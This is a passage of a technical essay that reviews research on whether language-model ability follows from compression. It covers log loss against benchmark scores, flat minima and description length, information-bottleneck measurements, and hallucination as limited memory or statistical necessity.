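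With these changes, the logarithm of the average score had a correlation of −0.956 with bits per character. On an exponential curve like this, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. If a reduction of a tenth of a bit raised the score from 20 to 40, another tenth would raise it to 80. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was a short section of this curve.

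They prefer the curve because its typical error is 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. But the first error appears to be in the logarithm of the score and the second in the score itself, so comparing them doesn't show which shape fits better. Neither shape can hold everywhere. In the example, a third reduction of a tenth of a bit would take the score to 160 out of 100. The effect of the extra training is a more useful finding, because it moved models that had been above or below the curve closer to it. Part of the apparent difference in ability between models with similar loss came from how they laid out their answers or which tasks they had already been trained on.

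### When the loss is the same but the scores differ

Some models in Huang and colleagues' tables compress text almost equally well but have very different scores. StarCoderBase and Qwen-72B needed 0.255 and 0.256 bits per character for Python code, but their average coding scores were 33.8 and 44.7. DeepSeek 67B and Llemma-7B needed 0.430 and 0.431 bits per character for mathematics papers, but scored 44.2 and 34.7 in mathematics.

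A gap like this can arise without any difference in what the models have learned about the subject. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time. The other gives it 0.99 on nine questions and 0.0066 on the tenth. Both have an average loss of 0.74 bits, but the first gets all ten right and the second gets nine. Perplexity is another form of log loss, 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses such trade-offs between confidence and accuracy, and shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one.

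The training text is another likely cause, since these models learned from different collections. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the relation between a model's loss on one body of text and its loss on other texts and tasks depended on the training data. Changing the model's size, token list or training settings generally made little difference, as did replacing a transformer with Mamba, which has a quite different design. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) go further and adopt the working assumption that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities. If that were strictly true, description length would add nothing to an explanation of capabilities based on loss and training data.

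Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found exceptions in a controlled setting. Their models mostly learned to predict a missing token from the text on both sides of it, a task scored by the same kind of log loss. The researchers generated one collection of training text from a random grammar, one from a simple process with hidden states, and one from Meta's language model OPT, restricted to 2,000 different tokens. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate its entropy and train models until their loss almost reached it.

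The researchers produced models with nearly equal loss in three ways: continuing training after the loss had stopped falling, using larger networks, and adding a second training objective meant to worsen performance on a later task without raising the loss. For the grammar text, the later tasks were to identify hidden grammatical categories in a sentence. They measured performance by training a simple classifier on each network's internal representations. They also gave the classifier a table of the exactly correct probabilities in place of a network's representations.

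| Source of the representations | Pretraining loss | Task A, per cent correct | Task B, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Table of correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The table of probabilities has the lowest possible loss and the worst scores. Making the network larger, with almost no change in loss, improved accuracy by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden-state text and 2.0 on the OPT text. Longer training after the loss had settled added 1.6 points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the hidden-state text.

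These gaps are modest, and the models and texts are much simpler than those behind a chatbot. But the gaps show that networks with the same training data and final loss can differ in how useful they are for later tasks, even when their predictions are almost the same. Conklin and colleagues looked for such differences in how much information the internal representations discard, while Liu and colleagues looked at the weights.

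### Could a flat minimum be a short description?

Liu and colleagues attribute the gaps to *flatness*. The loss is at a flat minimum when small changes to the weights barely raise it. They measured flatness with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along each weight, so a lower trace means a flatter minimum. The network trained with the spoiling objective had a trace of 19.34, compared with 8.01 for the ordinarily trained one, and scored 5.5 points lower on a third grammar task.

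Liu and colleagues also explain why training might find flat minima. Even a perfect language model can't predict every token, so each batch of text keeps changing the weights after the loss has reached its minimum. They prove that, under certain conditions, these changes move the weights towards flatter regions with the same loss. In a small artificial language of matching brackets, they prove that the flattest solution tracks the difference between the number of opening and closing brackets, which is what the later task requires. Other solutions fill in the hidden bracket equally well using random features that are useless for the later task. Outside this toy language, the evidence is a correlation. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) lists curvature among several proposed alternatives to pretraining loss.

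A defender of the compression account could try to claim this result. Liu and colleagues measured curvature, not code length, so what follows is an argument on the defender's behalf. A flat minimum tolerates coarser weights, which should shorten a code like Blier and Ollivier's variational one. If we round every weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing *s*, the average squared error is *s*²/12, and near a minimum the loss rises by about

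(*s*²/24) × trace of the Hessian.

For the same rise in loss, the network with the smaller trace can store its weights on a coarser grid. If the weights of both networks cover the same range, it needs fewer bits per weight, and the difference is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the larger trace to the smaller. With traces of 8.01 and 19.34, the difference is 0.64 bits per weight, or about 150 million bits for a network of 235 million weights. The two networks would then have the same log loss, and the one with the shorter description would do better on the later task.

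This works for that pair, but networks can differ in flatness and still have about the same description length. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights, *a* and *b*, returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.1. For an input of 1 and a squared-error loss with the input as the target, the trace is 2(*a*² + *b*²), which is 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second. A code that adjusts the precision of each weight to its size would need about the same number of bits for both.

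The larger networks are a more serious difficulty. On the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the networks grew, while accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. By the calculation above, the lower trace saves a third of a bit per weight, far too little to offset the bits needed for the additional weights. To compare networks of different sizes, Liu and colleagues treated a small network as a large one with duplicated weights. That network is sharper and does worse, yet its description is very short for its size, since it needs only the small network's weights and an instruction to copy them. Here the flatter network does better but has the longer two-part code. The defender could switch to a prequential code, but would then need evidence about learning speed instead of flatness.

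Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish between models close to the minimum loss either, because they make nearly the same predictions on the training text, and one short program could reproduce the predictions of all of them. Any difference in description length has to come from the networks themselves, and it depends on how they are encoded.

The defender's argument is testable if someone chooses that encoding before looking at the scores. Researchers could train many networks of the same design on the same text to the same loss, encode each one in as few bits as possible without raising its loss, and check whether the networks with shorter codes do better on later tasks. Including networks for which flatness and code length predict different results would help. The outcome isn't obvious, because the network with the shortest variational code in Blier and Ollivier's experiments was a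 poor classifier.

### After post-training

Huang and colleagues left out models that had gone through post-training, because these no longer model arbitrary text. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured how post-training affects compression. Their score divides the bits a model saves per token, after a fixed adjustment, by the logarithm of the computing it uses. On a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B scored 0.17628 as a base model and 0.15995 after training to follow instructions. Under the paper's formula, this means the log loss rose from 2.61 to about 3.20 bits per token.

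So the version meant for users compresses text worse, by more than a fifth. Yuan and colleagues found similar declines across modern models, generally larger in the most recent ones. They say that post-training improves performance on other tasks, though this comparison measures only compression. If ability rises while compression gets worse, the relation that Huang and colleagues found among base models is reversed between a base model and its own post-trained version. That would not contradict the loss-only account, which covers only training on log loss, but it would be a problem for anyone who wants to equate a chatbot's intelligence with how well it compresses text.

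ByteDance mixed artificial instruction examples into the training text of its standard base model, and also released a version trained without them. The compression scores were 0.17628 with the examples and 0.17633 without, a difference of about 0.002 bits per token. According to the developer's report, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the examples improved results on some benchmarks. The two models therefore compressed ordinary text almost equally well but had different benchmark results, and the obvious explanation is practice at following instructions.

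Even when post-training improves both perplexity and accuracy, the two improvements are only loosely related. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compared post-trained models with matched baselines. The correlation between improvement in perplexity and improvement in accuracy was 0.38 in one set of experiments and 0.30 in another, though the second result could be due to chance. Some models became more accurate with little or no improvement in perplexity.

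A base model's compression might still predict how well it does after further training, and Huang and colleagues mention early evidence of this from mathematics. The prediction isn't reliable for models that are close in loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of base models. Models in the same group had the same design and size and were trained on the same amount of text, differing only in *weight decay*, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, some models with similar pretraining loss had different accuracy, and in three of the five groups some models with lower loss did worse. By contrast, in *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), small transformers with clearly different perplexities scored almost the same after fine-tuning.

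The weight-decay models would suit the description-length test. They share a design and differ in weight decay, which acts directly on the weights, so researchers could use a code chosen in advance to check whether the models that adapt better also take fewer bits to describe.

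## What a network's internal representations discard

Liu and colleagues' networks predicted missing tokens almost equally well, but some had internal representations that were more useful for a later task. One theory about such differences, the *information bottleneck*, is that a good representation keeps whatever helps to predict the target and discards everything else about the input. Conklin and colleagues use this theory to argue that language models are lossy compressors. Compression in this sense applies to the passage a network is reading, not to the training text stored in its weights.

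### Counting what a representation keeps

The *mutual information* between two quantities is the average number of bits that knowing one of them saves in encoding the other. Suppose a sentence begins with "he", "she", "we" or "they", each equally often, and the next word is "was" or "were", whichever is grammatical. Encoding the verb takes 1 bit without knowing the pronoun and 0 bits after seeing it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If writers broke the rule one time in ten, encoding the verb would take about 0.47 bits even after seeing the pronoun, and the mutual information would be about 0.53 bits.

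Call the input X (the pronoun), the target Y (the verb) and the network's internal state Z. The information bottleneck looks for the Z that minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

The *input information*, I(X;Z), is the mutual information between the input and the internal state, and the *target information*, I(Y;Z), is the mutual information between the target and the internal state. The number β is how many bits of input information are worth keeping to gain one bit of target information. With β = 2 and no grammatical mistakes, four possible networks compare as follows.

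| What the internal state records | Input information | Target information | Value to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four pronouns it was | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Singular or plural | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Whether it was one of "he" and "they" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network that records the exact pronoun and one that records only whether the pronoun is singular or plural can both predict the verb perfectly, so they can have the same log loss. The bottleneck favours the second network because that network discards a distinction that doesn't affect the verb.

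Log loss covers only the target-information term of this formula. The lowest loss that any predictor can reach from Z is the entropy of Y minus the target information, so training has to raise the target information. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) accordingly describes the bottleneck as lossy compression with log loss as the measure of error. But the loss doesn't penalize input information. If ordinary training also reduces input information, that is an empirical finding that the loss-only account doesn't predict.

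### The dispute over small networks

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported such a discovery in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They trained small networks to give a yes-or-no answer about patterns of 12 binary digits. There are only 4,096 such patterns, so they could run all of them through a network and calculate what each layer retained. They divided the range of each neuron's output, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin the output fell into.

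Training had two phases. During the *fitting* phase, which took a few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the target. During the much longer *compression* phase, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted that minimizing the loss explains the fitting phase but not compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of training, in which each update uses only a small batch of examples. Once the error is low, the updates point in almost random directions, and they argued that this random drift erases details the answer doesn't depend on. They believed compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, but it didn't always help, even in their own experiments. When a network saw only 5 per cent of the patterns, its layers also lost information about the target during compression.

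In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced both phases with the original code and then changed the *activation function*, the formula that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. As the weights grow during training, most outputs move close to −1 or 1 and fall into the outermost bins. A neuron whose output is nearly always in one of two bins can carry only about 1 bit, so the estimate of information about the input drops. The compression phase disappeared with ReLU, a more widely used function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

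Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes compression and whether compression helps networks generalize. When they removed the randomness by using the whole dataset for every update, the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. They found simple linear networks that generalized well without compressing, and tanh networks that overfitted despite compressing.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out a more basic problem with the measurements. The original networks have no randomness once trained, and tanh gives different outputs for different inputs, so an internal state almost always identifies its input exactly, if only through tiny differences between numbers. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, the true input information is 12 bits throughout training. The estimates declined because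 the network was moving the representations of inputs with the same answer closer together, so that more of them fell into the same bins, and not because information was lost.

Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron so that the information the network's representations carry about the input could change. Small amounts of noise hardly affected accuracy on handwritten digits. In some networks, this information fell during training, and its changes tracked the degree of clustering in the representations. They also report evidence that compression and generalization may not be causally related.

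Later experiments haven't settled whether compression is a general phase of training. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reported both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, contrary to Saxe and colleagues' result. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer.

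The idea that learning involves ignoring irrelevant input survived in a weaker form. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the answer. The network's information about the other 70 rose at first and then fell, while its total information about the input kept rising. It discarded information about the irrelevant inputs while learning the relevant ones, with no separate compression phase.

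### Measuring a language model

The original method doesn't scale to language models, because recording every neuron's output in 50 bins would multiply the memory needed by 50. Conklin and colleagues instead use a *soft-entropy* estimator that Conklin had developed earlier. It works as follows:

1. Scale each internal representation to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 random directions. Divide each representation's weight among them, giving more to the directions closest to its own.
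3. Average these weights over all the text and calculate the entropy of the result. It is high if the representations point in many directions and low if they bunch together.
4. Repeat the calculation separately for each token, using only the places where that token occurs. The drop from the overall entropy to the average entropy for a single token is the estimated input information.

The estimates are averages over all the layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Input information is the overall entropy minus the average entropy for a single token, so if these are 0.90 and 0.80, the input information is 0.10. The calculation for target information is the same, except that the representations are grouped by the token that follows.

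Conklin and colleagues ran the models on 10,000 passages from C4, a large public collection of web text, using up to 512 tokens of each. Most long contexts occur only once, so nobody can estimate how much information a representation contains about a whole context. Instead, they measured how much it contains about the last one, two, three or four tokens, and about the same number of following tokens. They include tokens beyond the next one in the target because, during training, losses on later tokens also affect representations at earlier positions.

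The training analysis used OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers also released intermediate versions. The 7-billion-weight model first gained target information. As its loss began to level off, it started losing input information and moved towards the theoretical limit. The 32-billion model followed a similar course, but the 1-billion model oscillated after its first phase and slowly moved away from the limit. The 7-billion model's two phases also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, and with text from exam questions and chatbot training data instead of C4.

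Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. Results from other model families only partly fit this. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, also failed to approach the limit. But the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights went through both phases, while the one with 6.9 billion was still expanding its representations late in training. The researchers conclude that the larger Pythia model needed more training, since both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2. That is plausible, but it means we can't predict from size or training length alone whether a model will compress.

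### Forty-seven models and their scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models from six families, using their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives rank correlations, with input and target information measured for single tokens.

| Quantity | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Input information | −0.38 |
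| Target information | 0.08 |
| Target information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The correlation for target information is small enough to be due to chance. The ratio, which the researchers call *optimality*, correlated much more strongly with model performance. Better models tended to keep less information about the current token for each bit they kept about the next.

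*Preference information* measures how much a representation of an answer reveals about whether raters preferred it to another answer to the same prompt. It is the strongest predictor in the table, but it measures information the model retains, so its success doesn't support the idea that discarding information makes a model better. Conklin and colleagues also point out that the preferred answers were often more relevant or correct. A model that can tell right answers from wrong ones would have high preference information and would probably do well on tests.

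On the instruction-following benchmark, which includes requests such as writing a given number of words, the correlation with the ratio was only 0.07, compared with 0.39 for preference information. How closely a model approaches the limit on web text apparently does little to predict whether it will follow instructions, which it learns to do largely in post-training.

### How close are the models to optimal compression?

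In these results, the researchers define "optimal" relative to an approximation of the true limit. The true limit is a curve showing the most information about the target that a representation can hold for each amount of information it keeps about the input. Calculating this curve for a language model would be about as hard as building one, and the researchers' attempts failed for vocabularies of more than about 50,000 tokens. They instead used a straight line on which each bit of input information yields a full bit of target information, and they acknowledge that the true limit is generally lower.

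In the pronoun example, if writers break the grammatical rule one time in ten, a network that records only singular or plural has 1 bit of input information and 0.53 bits of target information. Its ratio is therefore 0.53, even though it can't discard anything more without predicting the verb less well. A ratio below 1 can reflect the unpredictability of language as well as waste in the network. This is less of a problem when comparing models tested on the same text.

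The straight line also assumes that a representation gets all its information about the target from the measured input. This assumption fails when the input is only the current token, because the representation also draws on earlier text. A network could discard all information about the current token, predict the next one from the words before it, and end up above the line. A high ratio may therefore partly reflect good use of context. Conklin and colleagues' other results fit this reading, since in better models a smaller share of the information concerned the current token and a larger share concerned the few tokens before it. That shift could occur without any decrease in the total information the representation holds.

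With three or four tokens of context, the 7B model lost target information as well as input information late in training. The bottleneck theory predicts instead that a model will keep target information while it discards the rest. The researchers suggest that the model lost both because long stretches of text before and after a given point are so similar that a model can't compress one without the other. The model's loss was still falling slowly, so its next-token predictions were not getting worse. The estimated target information evidently doesn't directly measure what the model uses to predict.

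Goldfeld and colleagues' objection applies here too. The measurement blurs the representations by dividing them among 100 random directions. The trained network doesn't do this, so a lower estimate may show only that the representations are arranged differently. Saxe and colleagues had shown that two networks can compute the same function, like the pair of two-weight networks in the flatness example, and still get different estimates because one stretches its internal state more than the other. The soft-entropy estimate ignores length, so uniform stretching doesn't affect it. It would still change if a simple network stretched some directions more than others and the next layer undid the change.

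Conklin and colleagues claim only to compare models on a fixed sample of text, not to measure a model's true entropy. The comparisons may well be sound, but a model's absolute distance from the limit means much less.

### The control for log loss

The equal-loss comparison depends on whether the ratio still predicts benchmark scores among models with the same log loss. Conklin and colleagues report correlations that take into account the number of weights, but none that take into account log loss. An appendix compares the ratio with the loss, but only during the training of the 7B OLMo2 model, where the ratio began to rise as the loss levelled off.

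This gap matters because Huang and colleagues found that log loss on new text already strongly predicts benchmark scores among base models. A higher ratio may be a by-product of predicting text well, in which case it would explain nothing about the scores that log loss doesn't. The near-zero correlation for target information doesn't rule this out. An estimate that tracked log loss closely should have predicted the scores much better, so this one can't replace the missing control.

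The control should take little extra compute, because running a model on text to get its representations also produces the probabilities needed to calculate its loss. The comparison should include only base models, since post-training changes both the loss on ordinary text and the scores. The 47 models also come from only six families, and models in the same family often share training data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than 47 unrelated models would. A stronger test would train networks on the same data to the same loss, as Liu and colleagues did, and check whether those with higher ratios do better on later tasks.

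In his essay for general readers, Conklin claims that language models generalize because they compress. He argues that discarding detail forces a model to put things with similar roles close together, so an unfamiliar prompt lands near familiar ones that the model already knows how to continue sensibly. This is plausible, and the kind of clustering Goldfeld and colleagues observed would be part of it. But Saxe and colleagues found that some networks generalized without compressing and others compressed without generalizing. The correlation across 47 models isn't enough to establish that large language models differ from those networks.

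### Keeping more than the answer needs

Evidence from other methods suggests that large models retain a great deal of information that their next output doesn't require. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that accept images as well as text. They showed each model computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. The answer carries at most 1 bit. They then trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict a given fact from the model's internal representations.

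The probes recovered nearly everything, including the sphere's size and material and the colours of objects not mentioned in the question, but they recovered the sphere's position less accurately. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" revealed mainly things that could change the answer, such as image blur. When the researchers included the scores for more tokens, they began to recover the irrelevant details again.

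The probe results are consistent with Conklin and colleagues' low estimates of input information, because a trained probe can detect a faint but consistent signal that disappears when an estimator divides every representation among 100 random directions. A low estimate is therefore not evidence that the model has discarded something. However, the probes don't prove that the model uses the information they detect.

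Fedzechkina and colleagues also raise a difficulty for the theory itself. The bottleneck defines irrelevance relative to a target, but a general-purpose model may need a detail that is useless for the current answer, such as the colour of the cube in the corner, to answer a follow-up question. They leave open what the target should be for such a model. Unless a researcher specifies it in advance, almost anything the model keeps can count as relevant to something.

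Even for prediction alone, a network sometimes has to keep information that doesn't help with the next token, because later tokens depend on it. Suppose two random binary digits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. A network that kept only what helps predict the next digit could therefore discard the first one, but it couldn't then predict the third.

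*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with small transformers trained on sequences of this sort, generated by processes with hidden states. An ideal observer tracks how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These probabilities are the observer's *belief state*, and they contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The researchers found that a linear map could recover the belief states from the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. For one process the belief states form an intricate fractal, and the recovered points reproduced it. For the process with the random digits, the network's layers taken together also distinguished belief states that give the same next-symbol probabilities.

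This result supports the bottleneck theory's claim about what networks keep, provided that the target is the whole future of the sequence. It doesn't test whether networks discard the rest, because a linear map could recover belief states while ignoring any amount of other information in the representation. The loss-only account can also explain much of the result, since training sums the losses at every position and so rewards keeping information that becomes useful later. But that account doesn't predict the simple geometric form in which the belief states appear.

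### Compact categories and tangled networks

A more compact representation may also be less useful to people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) compared language models' representations of words with results from classic psychological studies in which people sorted items into categories, such as birds and furniture, and judged how typical each item was. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers grouped the models' representations of the same words, then scored the people's groups and the models' groups by adding the information needed to describe the groups to the variation within them.

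The models' groups matched the human categories well above chance, but their representations only weakly reflected how typical each item was of its category. By the formula, the models' groups balanced compactness against lost detail better than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues suggest that people keep distinctions that help them reason and act in varied situations. But the formula measures variation within the models' own representations, so it may favour groups formed from them. Still, a good compression score doesn't guarantee that a model has kept the distinctions people care about.

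Mutual information also can't measure how well a network organizes the information it keeps. Any reversible rearrangement of a representation leaves its mutual information unchanged, even if the individual neurons come to encode entirely different features, so a tidy representation and a scrambled version of it count as equally compressed. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat this invariance as an advantage.

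In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe networks that produce almost identical outputs but respond very differently to changes in their weights. Each small network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. Changing single weights in the conventionally trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways unrelated to its parts.

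Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's representation *fractured* because it handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull, in several unconnected pieces, and *entangled* because it mixes things that should be independent. The two networks have nearly the same error at every point of the picture, which makes this a strict equal-loss comparison, but they differ in how easily someone could adapt them. The networks are tiny and each produces a single picture, and the researchers present the extension to large language models as a hypothesis.

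## Whether hallucination is loss from compression

Chiang's essay treats hallucinations as compression artifacts, but the code that corresponds to log loss is lossless and can't produce them.

Suppose a document gives an obscure person's birthday as 14 October, and the model, having learned nothing about her, gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. The date then adds about 8.5 bits to the compressed file, and the decoder uses those bits to recover "14 October" exactly. A chatbot answering from memory doesn't have the file. When a user asks for the birthday, a program picks a day at random according to the model's probabilities, which amounts to running the decoder on random bits instead of the stored ones. The answer is a fluent sentence containing a valid date, but the date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

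The probabilities in this example are as good as they can be without information about the date. The answer sounds confident only because a sentence stating a birthday reads the same whether the model gave the date a probability of 1/365 or 0.99.

The argument from a lossless code to Chiang's blurry copy needs two more premises. The first is that the model generates text without the stored remainder, which is true whenever it answers from its weights alone. The second is that facts are missing from the weights because there was no room for them. This is less certain, because a person's birthday could also be missing if the training text never mentioned it or mentioned it too rarely for the model to learn.

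### Dividing a limited memory among facts

If models hallucinate because they lack room, we should be able to predict which facts a model will lose. For example, four facts might account for 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 of the questions a model has to answer. The error on each fact is 1 when the model stores nothing about it, and each bit the model stores about it halves the error. The best allocation of memory minimizes the average error, weighted by how often each fact is asked about.

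Each bit removes half of the weighted error that its fact still contributes. The first bit would remove 4/15 if spent on the commonest fact but only 1/30 if spent on the rarest, so it goes to the commonest. The two commonest facts then contribute 4/15 each, and each of them gets one of the next two bits. Continuing in the same way gives these results:

| Bits available | Best split, from commonest to rarest | Weighted error |
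|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 15/15 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 7/15 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4/15 |
| 10 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2/15 |

With 3 or 6 bits, the best model uses no memory on the rarest fact, however often it appears. If the training text mentioned the four facts 15 million times in all, the rarest would appear a million times, and the best 6-bit model would still store nothing about it. Dividing the memory equally is worse, since four bits split evenly leave an error of 1/2, while three bits spent on the right facts leave only 7/15.

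### Frequency thresholds in trained models

*Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of language models on this kind of allocation. It starts from the *Kolmogorov structure function*, which gives the length of the shortest code for the data that any model can achieve within a given limit on the model's description length. For the 1,000 coin tosses discussed earlier, the first 7 bits or so of the model save more than 500 bits of code. After that, extra bits can do little except record individual tosses, and each saves about one bit of code.

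For text, Pan and colleagues expect a small model to use its bits for grammar, which recurs in every sentence. Larger models should add common facts, then rarer ones, and a model with bits left over would store noise, such as the exact phrasing of a sentence. Whatever doesn't fit in the model goes into the remaining code, which a chatbot lacks.

No procedure can compute the structure function, so the researchers analyse an artificial source of text called the *syntax-knowledge model*. Each sentence expresses a piece of knowledge in one of a fixed number of grammatical patterns, while the stock of knowledge keeps growing. A new sentence is either about an existing topic, with a probability roughly proportional to how often that topic has come up before, or about a new one. A few topics become very common and many stay rare. Their frequencies follow a *power law*, meaning that a topic's frequency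 falls as a fixed power of its rank.

For the best possible learner, Pan and colleagues prove that the average number of avoidable bits per sentence, after N sentences, is at most of the order of

A / N^(1−α) + B / N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term comes from knowledge and the second from grammar, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when new topics keep appearing faster. With α = 1/2, a hundred times as much text divides the grammar term by 100 but the knowledge term only by 10. Their trained models behaved accordingly. The loss first fell for facts of every frequency, which the researchers interpret as learning grammar, and then fell for common facts before rare ones.

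To study memory, they leave grammar aside and imagine a model built with full knowledge of the source but limited to C bits. The frequency of the fact with rank *i* is proportional to *i*^(−1/α), and the error on a fact shrinks exponentially with the bits spent on it, as in the four-fact example. They prove that the smallest possible excess loss is then proportional to C^(1−1/α). If α is 1/2, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and doubling the capacity halves the excess loss. Facts beyond a certain rank contribute their whole frequency to the error, while more common facts each contribute about the same small amount. The same pattern appears in the table above, where the four facts contribute 2/15, 2/15, 2/15 and 1/15 when the model has 3 bits.

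The main experiments used artificial biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Each model failed to learn facts about people who appeared less often than a certain threshold, even after sufficient training, and this threshold was lower for larger models. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small model will hallucinate about people below its threshold even if they appeared many times in its training data.

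When all the people were equally common, the power law disappeared. As the models grew, the loss stayed almost flat, dropped sharply past a certain size and then levelled off again.

### What comes from memory and what from the frequencies

The predicted power law for error depends on the assumption that the frequencies of facts also follow a power law. If a memory of C bits stores the most common facts, using a fixed number of bits for each, the remaining error is the combined frequency of the facts left out. When the frequency of the *i*-th most common fact is proportional to *i*^(−1/α), that error shrinks as C^(1−1/α). Different frequencies would give a different curve for the same memory, as the experiment with equally common people confirms.

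Limited memory explains why the threshold changes with model size. The loss-only account predicts that models will be worse on rare facts, but it doesn't predict that a small model will fail on a fact that appears many times in its training text while a larger model trained on the same text succeeds. *Why Larger Models Learn More* found the same kind of dependence on size for rare tasks.

However, the allocation argument doesn't explain the flat stretch. A model with room for a tenth of the people could have stored those people completely, which should have lowered the excess loss by roughly a tenth, but the models apparently didn't do this. Pan and colleagues suggest that when no person is more common than the others, nothing in training indicates what to store first. In that case, trained networks don't allocate their capacity in the optimal way the theory assumes.

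The biography experiments follow earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. Their *Physics of Language Models* measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model could reproduce and found a maximum of about 2 bits per weight, compared with the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured with random strings. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. That would be enough for about 1.6 billion birthdays at 8.5 bits each, if the model stored nothing else. But the models reached 2 bits per weight only when training presented each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, they reached about 1 bit. So a current model probably has enough room for any single kind of fact, and it falls short because many kinds must share the space and because the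 text repeats some facts too seldom.

### Falsehoods that more memory would not prevent

Some falsehoods would remain even if a model had unlimited memory. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, which can't be worked out from other facts. They assume error-free training text in which each document contains at most one such fact. Their theorem applies to *calibrated* models. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text.

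For a training text of n documents, and with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the theorem says that

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

The share of facts seen once is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by the total number of documents. Suppose 200,000 of a million documents each contain a fact found nowhere else, and possible falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one. A perfectly calibrated model must then hallucinate at least 19.3 per cent of the factual claims it generates.

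The reason for counting facts seen once goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the documents in a large sample contain a fact that the rest of the sample doesn't, about a fifth of future documents will contain a fact that isn't in the sample. A calibrated model must therefore assign about a fifth of its probability to statements that don't appear in its training text. The theorem assumes that nothing in that text distinguishes the true statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. The model can make these errors even if it retains every fact in its training text, including those that appear only once, so "loss from compression" is the wrong description of them.

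Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear more than once in its training data, such as the titles of published articles. They suggest limited capacity as a possible cause of these hallucinations, because a model's weights must also store much besides article titles.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They use the base model as a judge of whether a response is valid. The judge classifies a response as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and the test set consists half of valid responses and half of random errors. They prove that

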